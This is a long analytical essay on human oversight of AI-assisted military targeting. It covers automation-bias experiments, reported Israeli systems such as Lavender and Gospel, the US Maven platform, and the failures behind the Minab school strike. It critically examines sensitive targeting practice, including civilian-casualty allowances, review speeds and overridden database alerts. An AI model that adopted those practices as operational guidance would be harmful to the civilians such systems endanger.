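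These effects are large, but participants had little to go on besides the robot's advice. The image didn't show who was there, and participants weren't told whether their earlier answers had been right, so they had no good way to discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Those who gave in to the robot had initially been about 50 percent confident, compared with about 66 percent for those who kept their answer. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

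### West Point cadets and the general public

Neither those experiments nor Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) used soldiers as participants. The 2024 study surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. It found that automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI and less common among those who knew more. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

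In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. Some of the harder rounds hid one of the three features. After giving a first answer, participants received advice from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", except in the control rounds, and could change their answer. The source either had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

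| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, and the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives limited support to the AI part of that explanation, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets also differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure, and the 236 who took part, of 529 invited, volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit. The public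 had answered the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, which they count as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates distrust. The AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so participants "rejected" its correct advice about nine times out of ten. Most of the cadets, at least, had probably already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

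The measure of automation bias is also incomplete, because it counts people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one but not those who had already made the same mistake as the machine. In real targeting, an analyst who shares the software's mistake would approve the target just as readily as one who deferred to the software.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

A much larger experiment found soldiers more suspicious of software than of people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler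 and Michael Gross. He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because an officer who rejected AI targets at random would also approve fewer of them, without being any better at telling correct targets from mistaken ones. The added detail made people as willing to rely on the software as on human officers, but that is an improvement only if the extra approvals were correct. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

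In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-screen AI labels change decisions to shoot. They showed video clips to 81 trainee officers, who played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting colleagues. A person came into view carrying a weapon or something harmless. An AI label identified the object correctly in a third of the scenarios and incorrectly in another third, and the rest had no label. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

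In the researchers' model of the clear footage, trainees had about a 94 percent chance of making the correct decision when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance when the same person held a harmless, oddly shaped camera. Correct labels could have prevented some of the mistaken shots, but they did not significantly help. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first wrong one. That was reasonable, since half the labels were wrong, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about how they would treat a system that is usually right. Writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, members of the team said it would be "too hasty" to conclude that such tools will have no effect in battle.

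Surveys of attitudes cannot show whether human approval adds independent judgment. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges which features would make them trust AI in high-level decisions. They preferred non-lethal uses, precision, some human control and international oversight. An officer may hold those views and still approve a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift.

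### When the adviser changes its mind

Advice can also change what people think is right. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months in a simulated command center with an assistant that helped to gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a fictional war. Six million soldiers would die if they spared every civilian, and four million civilians would die if they spared every soldier.

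After the cadets made a first choice, their assistant advised them to minimize total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Robot and human assistants had almost the same influence at the first step (49 and 48 percent). Few cadets said they had simply done as the assistant asked. Most gave moral reasons for whichever answer they had just chosen.

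The dilemma has no agreed answer, so these changes were not necessarily mistakes. The second recommendation may also have been easier to accept because it was closer to what many cadets had initially wanted, and Tossell and colleagues did not test the opposite order. Even so, an officer's sincere explanation of a decision is weak evidence that the officer reached it independently, whether the advice came from software or a person.

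### Giving an order, passing it on and carrying it out

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have studied how far people feel they caused a harmful act when someone else orders it or carries it out. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, published in 2020, participants either chose freely whether to give another person a painful electric shock or followed an experimenter's orders. They rated their responsibility for the whole episode and, after each action, estimated the time between the action and its effect. People usually judge this interval to be shorter when they feel they caused the effect, so the estimates measure that feeling indirectly.

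Caspar and other colleagues tested distance more directly in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022). Participants ordered a shock, passed on someone else's order, or delivered the shock themselves. In brain scans, regions associated with empathy were less active when participants gave or relayed the order than when they delivered the shock, with little difference between giving and relaying it. In a second experiment, commanders felt no more like the author of the act than intermediaries did, whether a person or a robot carried out the order.

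If the same is true of strikes, an approving general may feel little more involved than a staff officer who forwards the list, which would be a reason not to rely on a commander's conscience as the main safeguard. But a shock in a laboratory is very different from a bombing, and brain activity does not show how carefully someone would check a target. Feeling less involved in a strike also does not make anyone less responsible for it.

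Refusing an order may also feel different to soldiers than to civilians. A 2025 brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, found that officer cadets felt less authorship than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even when they did so for someone else's benefit. A software recommendation may feel like an order if the commander expects the staff to approve most of the list.

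### Remedies

One way to protect independent judgment is to make people decide before they see the advice. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments did this, and those advised by the robot still reversed most of their answers that conflicted with its advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the results do not show how much an initial judgment helps. Recording each officer's first and final answers would at least let a commander see how often officers changed their answers after seeing the software's advice and, where the correct answer later became known, whether the changes were improvements.

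Holbrook and colleagues point to stronger versions, such as making users deliberate before the advice appears or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which steps that forced people to think reduced overtrust. The participants were planning healthy meals, a very different task from working through a target list during a war.

West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they believed the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they believed it was still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not make them more accurate, because both kinds of source were right equally often. In real use, telling people how thoroughly a source was tested helps only if the testing resembled the conditions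 of the strike.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs get users to question an output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. If two reviewers each independently caught 30 percent of the errors, the 70 wrong approvals in the earlier calculation would fall to 49. But reviewers who read the same folder will tend to miss the same things. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors can't be seen in the folder because, as with the workshop, the underlying record is out of date, and each reviewer catches half of the other 60. The first reviewer would leave 70 errors, the second would leave 55, and even ten reviewers would leave about 40.

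Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that human operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. For the reason above, this would help less than it seems to unless each stage brings in new evidence. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* argues that some precautions should not depend on the operator at all. For example, a rule that removes old records from the list would catch errors that all ten reviewers missed.

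### From the laboratory to a targeting staff

Most of the experiments gave one person a few seconds or minutes, while a staff preparing a planned strike may have hours or days, several specialists and a lawyer. Critics can therefore fairly say that the research tests the wrong situation, though that leaves aside the disputed reports of very short reviews in Gaza.

More time does not always help, though. Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the final image for as long as they wanted, but many still deferred to a robot whose advice was random, because looking longer could not reveal what the missing symbol had been. The Australian trainees could see the person and the object themselves, and they largely ignored the labels. An officer who approves a target from a summary is probably more like Holbrook's participants, who had nothing to check the robot's advice against.

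Reviewers could also do worse in real work than in the laboratory. The advice in these experiments was usually wrong about half the time, which gave people good reason to be suspicious if they could detect the errors. If software is right nine times out of ten, a reviewer may approve dozens of good targets in a row and come to expect the next one to be good. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who keep deferring to software may lose the skill to assess targets without it. None of the experiments followed reviewers through months of real operations.

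Adding a person does not guarantee a better result. Lushenko cites research showing that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. An officer who overrules many correct recommendations and accepts many wrong ones could make a good system worse. Kahn and colleagues add that an armed force could itself lead officers to accept wrong recommendations by instructing them to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The officers would then be following procedure, and the responsibility would lie with whoever wrote it.

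A force could measure its own catch rate, rather than guess it from experiments on cadets, by putting targets it knows to be wrong into the review queue and counting how many the staff reject, with safeguards to stop any strike on them. Airport security services test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays. The test should also include correct targets, so that staff could not score well by rejecting everything. A general who learned that the reviewers caught three in ten planted errors, and who kept the same pace of strikes, could no longer say that human approval had seemed a sufficient check.

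## What is reported of targeting systems in Gaza and in the US military

Outsiders cannot measure how many wrong targets Israeli or American reviewers catch. Their information comes from anonymous officers, official statements and suppliers' demonstrations. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that it is difficult to identify the software's role in a particular use of force without privileged access. The reports do include some details that the experiments could not provide, such as how long officers say they looked at real targets and who had authority to approve them.

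### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Most of the public detail about Israel's systems comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call. The magazine's *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) covers the Gospel, and its *Lavender* (2024) covers Lavender and "Where's Daddy?". More comes from the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, December 2024), for which reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

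| System | Reported inputs | Output | Reported human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Phone calls, satellite images, phone signals | Buildings to bomb, including suspects' homes | Someone looks over each target, often briefly |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely a person is to be a militant | For junior suspects, a check that the person is male |
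| "Where's Daddy?" | Names from the target lists, location tracking | An alert when the person enters the family home | An officer marks the house for bombing, within a limit on civilian deaths |

The Israeli army has publicly praised the Gospel's speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's AI-based target center produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. Someone who worked at the center told +972 Magazine that staff followed a checklist and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. By that measure, an analyst who spent an hour finding a reason to reject a target would look unproductive.

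Lavender learns from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scores people in the population by how closely they resemble those members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. According to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, the training data also included civil defense workers, which made the system more likely to select civilians.

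### Six officers' account of Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers, all unnamed, told +972 Magazine that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. Their main claims were these:

- At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.
- About 10 percent of the people it marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The army got this figure by checking several hundred names by hand, and then let staff act on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.
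- One senior officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the voice was a man's.
- The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but this is not a count of people killed by mistake, because a name on the list did not always lead to a strike. The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender only about two weeks into the war, and that tracking expanded to everyone on the list a few weeks later. The number of strikes based on Lavender alone is therefore unknown.

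The error rate may also have exceeded 10 percent at times. B. said that on days without enough targets, staff attacked people with lower scores, and that lowering the threshold added police officers and civil defense workers to the targets. A check at one threshold cannot establish the error rate at a lower one.

B. said the most common mistake happened when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check on the suspect's sex could not catch this, because the officer would hear a male voice and take it as confirmation. The check could not catch any man who had been wrongly marked, however long the officer listened.

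B. handled dozens of targets a day. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone did not force him to work that fast. By his account, the procedure required nothing more. He said he had "zero added value as a human", but he also defended the system because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but checking would require the error rate for targets that grieving officers chose by hand, which the army has not published.

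Another officer described adding about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative, because the pace of attacks had dropped. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

### What the Israeli army denies

In a statement to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It said commanders must also weigh the expected civilian harm for each target individually, which contradicts the officers' claim of a fixed allowance.

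Part of this denial is about what the rules require, and that part could be true even if some units ignored them. At least eight officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

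The dispute over what Lavender is remains harder to settle. The soldiers and officials who spoke to The New York Times described a database of suspects' phone numbers and home addresses, which is close to the army's version. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Whether or not he meant Lavender, his lecture is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that it uses no AI to identify militants.

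Human Rights Watch concluded in *Questions and Answers* (2024) that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The army, however, told The Washington Post, in a report that the NZ Herald carried, that its tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage". In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analyst at RUSI, a British defense think tank, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but concedes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

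Later reporting has revealed more about the surveillance behind such systems than about the reviews. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off cloud services to Unit 8200 after +972 Magazine revealed that the army was storing millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on the company's servers. The Lieber Institute at West Point discusses whistleblowers' claims that facial recognition in Gaza flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants and led to wrongful arrests.

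### The order of October 7, 2023

At 1 p.m. on the day of the Hamas attack, according to Kingsley, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of targets that had never been a priority, including the lowest-ranking fighters. The officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. The limit was sometimes five expected deaths and rarely ten or more.

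The evidence for this order is firmer than the evidence about Lavender. Reporters reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew about them. A senior officer said the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake. The army acknowledged the change but said its methods were lawful.

An order like this lets lower-ranking officers approve more strikes, but the effective decision moves up to the high command. Suppose a mid-ranking officer could previously approve strikes expected to kill up to five civilians, and had to send anything above that to a general. A strike on one junior fighter in a house with 14 civilians would have gone to the general, who would have weighed those 14 lives against that fighter. After the order, the officer can approve the strike. But the high command, without knowing anything about the house, has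 already decided that a junior fighter can be worth up to 20 civilian lives.

The officer could still refuse, since 20 was a ceiling and the law still required a judgment about each attack, but in practice officers can come to treat a ceiling as a norm. On October 8, the high command also allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called the daily limit a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, warned that officers might read it as a quota. The high command removed the limit two days after setting it. Strikes near schools and health facilities, and those that endangered more than 100 civilians, still needed senior approval.

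A change in the limit on predicted civilian deaths can affect a whole database of targets at once. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that when the general directive becomes "Collateral Damage 5", staff may strike every target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. If a database held 1,000 targets, 200 with five or fewer predicted deaths and 800 with 20 or fewer, raising the limit from five to 20 would permit strikes on 600 more targets before anyone had reread a file.

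How well the limit works also depends on the accuracy of the estimate that staff compare with it. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers then typically assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings. If a building housed 40 people before the war and three-quarters of the neighborhood had left, the estimate would be ten, well under the limit. But if 30 displaced relatives had moved in, the true number would be 40. Three officers told The New York Times that the model did not account for this kind of crowding.

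Hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a man who handled money for Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so the people who set the limits had little way to learn whether the estimates were right. A commander needs that information to answer for limits set in advance.

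From November 2023 the army tightened some rules. It halved the number of civilians officers could endanger to hit a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.

### How Maven recommends and ranks

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main US targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has drawn on more since then.

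Image-recognition software finds a possible target in satellite or drone imagery and draws a yellow box around it. A user selects the box, and Maven proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, with their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same program. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

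Maven can rank targets as well as the means of striking them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes target lists sorted by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and ordered by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can take in damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Accounts differ on what language models contribute. A former Maven technology chief, whom CSIS cites, said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives them a smaller role. In his account, models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents, while Maven suggests targets. Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours* relays a Washington Post report that Maven, powered by Claude, suggested targets,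 supplied coordinates and ranked them. (The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a contract dispute.)

A reviewer should check a model that suggests targets for wrong buildings added to the list, and a model that only summarizes for omissions. For example, a summary can leave out the one sentence that says a building has changed hands, and the officer who reads the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

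### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS says this was ten times as many as was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These were not necessarily the 1,000 targets US forces struck, and the number of strikes doesn't show how many targets software chose. Former military leaders told Albergotti that fixed sites usually come from lists the United States has compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

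The best-known claim about staffing is that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but this comparison does not establish that because it does not report how many targets were wrong.

A force that cuts its targeting staff has fewer people who can check targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer can review 1,000 targets in about 5.6 hours. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 hours of work. Split among 20 people, that is 25 hours each, longer than the first day of the war, while among 2,000 people it is 15 minutes each. Many of those 2,000 did other jobs, but some could have checked targets.

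The first day of a planned campaign is the easiest to prepare for, because staff can review fixed targets in the weeks beforehand. The later days are a better test of whether staff can review every target. At 340 targets a day, spending half an hour on each would take 170 hours, or 17 officers working ten-hour shifts. If three specialists each spent half an hour on every target, the force would need 51 people, a small number for a system with more than 50,000 users. Fresh images and lawyers' time are scarcer than officers' time, but a shortage of reviewers is a poor reason to rush a planned strike.

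The same calculation is harder for Gaza. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or 18.5 ten-hour days for 100 officers. Properly confirming that a stranger belongs to an armed group probably takes far longer. One Israeli officer argued that a junior militant did not justify the manpower, but if so, the army could also have struck fewer junior militants.

### Assurances that humans decide

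American officials describe Maven as an aid to human decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift data so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that engineers had built tools to "amplify human judgment".

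In his statement, he also credits the technology with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also says that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours, so "seconds" presumably describes only part of the process. He gives no figure for how long a person spends reviewing a target, which would show how much room the tools leave for judgment.

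Some members of Congress accept the assurances. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. Others want rules, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force.

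On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because targeting could outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They offered no measurement of any reviewer's performance, but their warning fits the results of the experiments with random advice. Wittman's assurance and the witnesses' warning can both be correct, because a human can be in the loop for every strike without adding anything to most of the decisions.

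### Both systems on the five measures

The table uses the officers' account for Gaza, which the Israeli army disputes, and public descriptions of Maven for the United States. The Israeli columns cover only junior suspects in the early weeks of the war.

| Measure | Israeli high command | Israeli approving officer | US staff and commanders using Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Set the limits days or weeks ahead | Often hours between the last check and the strike | Review a day or two ahead for planned targets, perhaps minutes for moving ones |
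| Rank | The top | The middle | Depends on the strike |
| Causal steps | Several | One or two | One or two |
| Knowledge of the target | None of the particular person | A man's voice and an estimate of civilians | A combined picture, as reliable as its sources |
| Targets covered | Every target within the limits | Usually one, though one officer added 1,200 to the tracking system | Not public |

Few causal steps separated the Israeli officer from the strike, but he knew almost nothing about the person he approved for killing. Giving the decision to a general would have changed little if the general had the same voice recording and estimate.

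Maven could do more to narrow the gap between what people at different levels of command know. Stanley says everyone from a forward operator to the President can work from the same picture. But an outdated record, like the one officials blame for the strike on a school in Minab, would mislead them all.

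## The Minab school strike, step by step

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Most of the people they killed were children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard runs, and the American target record still listed it as military. The mistake closely resembles the one in the invented case of the furniture workshop, but the school building had been civilian for about ten years rather than five months.

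The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most public information about the decisions behind the strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The evidence that the missiles were American is firmer. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) also cited unnamed officials who said the military had made a preliminary finding of an American "targeting error".

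According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles hit the compound in quick succession. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. A UN fact-finding mission found two hits on the school and seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to its report, quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

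Sources differ on the death toll. The UN mission counted at least 156 dead. Iranian authorities reported 168 in March, but the breakdown in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) adds up to only 150 (66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents). The International Commission of Jurists (2026) put the toll at 175 or more, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put it at about 180. Several sources agree that roughly 120 children were killed, though they may all be relying on Iranian figures.

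### The reported chain

Nobody has published the names of the people involved or the times of their decisions, so the distances in this table are estimates based on their roles.

| Reported step | Who could have stopped it | What they knew | Distance from the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst records the change in a tool with no link to the target database | The analyst, or whoever ran the two systems | The analyst knew the site had changed | Years, and every later step |
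| The database keeps the old label | The staff who maintained the record | Perhaps only the label, though public sources showed a school | Years to days, with thousands of records to maintain |
| Senior commanders bypass warnings to recheck old targets | Those commanders | That the intelligence on many targets was badly out of date | Probably days, a few steps, many targets at once |
| Maven includes the site in its recommendations | Targeting staff at US Central Command | The label, and a recent image if they opened one | Days or hours, two or three steps |
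| Civilian-harm specialists do not assess the site | Commanders who could have asked them, and officials who cut their numbers | Probably nothing about this school | Days for the commanders, about a year for the cuts |
| Crews fire the missiles | The approving commander, then the crews | The commander had the target file, and the crews had coordinates | Hours or less, one step or none |

### A note in the wrong system

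Satellite images show that the building was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Blue and pink decorations appeared on the walls, and fresh paint marked out a sports field on the asphalt. The school also had an online presence for years.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that an American intelligence analyst had spotted the change years before the war. The analyst entered a note in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database for choosing targets, so the information never reached commanders. This account comes from a summary on a Russian state news site, *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026). An excerpt in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026) shows that Bloomberg attributed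 its findings to "people familiar with the matter".

The analyst was further from the strike than almost anyone else in the chain, but knew more about the building than the people who later approved the strike. It would be harsh to blame the analyst for not doing more unless he or she knew that the note would not be acted on. Dennis Thompson's method of describing a failure narrowly works well here because we can answer the question of whose job it was to enter the note in the database. The answer may be that nobody had the job and a particular official should have assigned it.

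The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target intelligence to the US commands, had labeled the building as part of the base. In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. Officers there reportedly turned the data into coordinates without checking it against recent images.

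Just Security argues that the label did not relieve anyone at Central Command of the duty to verify, which targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander all shared. But a lawyer who read only the old label would have found the target lawful, and Just Security calls this a systemic failure rather than an individual one. That seems too generous to the officials who ran the target databases. They could have foreseen this kind of error after 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

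### The warnings before the strike

The most serious allegation concerns people much closer to the strike. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) reports that senior commanders disregarded database alerts about badly outdated intelligence on possible Iranian targets and approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of its unnamed sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly called for new checks.

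If this is right, the software did at least one useful thing by flagging the targets, and people overrode it. The commanders could have prevented the strike by sending the flagged targets back, even if they knew nothing about the school.

Suppose 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried an alert. Spending half an hour on each would take 150 hours, or one ten-hour day for 15 officers. The United States also chose when to start the war. Commanders might reasonably have wanted to hit missile launchers before the launchers were moved, but they could have left a building for the second day because it would still be there.

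There may have been another reason to hurry. The UN mission reported that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the account of a fixed target from an old list. Information about a person's location is out of date within hours, so somebody would have needed a recent reason to think he was there. Both accounts could be true if the staff believed he was at the base and chose which buildings to hit from an old map. They would then have had a better excuse for acting quickly, but also an obvious reason to look at a current picture.

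Reviewers should have looked at the site at least once more before the strike. Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers go over planned targets 24 to 48 hours ahead. They commonly send anything odd to computer-vision software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The experts he consulted did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab.

That order of work is a weakness because a reviewer with no older image for comparison has little reason to suspect a change, and the software that could find the change runs only after the reviewer suspects one. A painted sports field might not have been enough to raise suspicion, because military bases have them too. If the software had run the comparison automatically on every old record, finding the change would not have depended on a reviewer's suspicion.

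### Two accounts of what the AI did

In March, Albergotti reported that humans were to blame, not AI. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, most of them unnamed. They said the compound was probably on the existing list of fixed targets. They also said analysts missed subtle changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to record it. Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

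Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger part. Its sources, also unnamed, were officials familiar with the Pentagon investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says they described a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Maven reportedly included the site in its recommendations, and staff were overconfident in the system. Chennamkulath also writes that "at least some" analysts had identified the changes at the site, so Albergotti's sources were probably wrong to suggest that everyone had missed them.

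Both accounts blame people for the false label, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Albergotti's sources were explaining where the label came from, while Bloomberg's were also explaining why nobody caught it. Bloomberg's sources had six more months of information and knew the investigation's findings, so their account deserves more weight, although officials may find it convenient to put some of the blame on software. Just Security suggested that the two accounts might fit together if Maven took in old DIA labels without a step to verify them. In that case, Maven did not create the error, but it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

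The same strike could have happened without Maven, because a staff working from paper would have had the same wrong label. But that staff could not have prepared 1,000 strikes for one day. With a tenth as many targets, they might have left out a minor naval base, or somebody might have had time to look at it properly. On this view, AI contributed mainly by making a faster campaign possible, and commanders set the pace.

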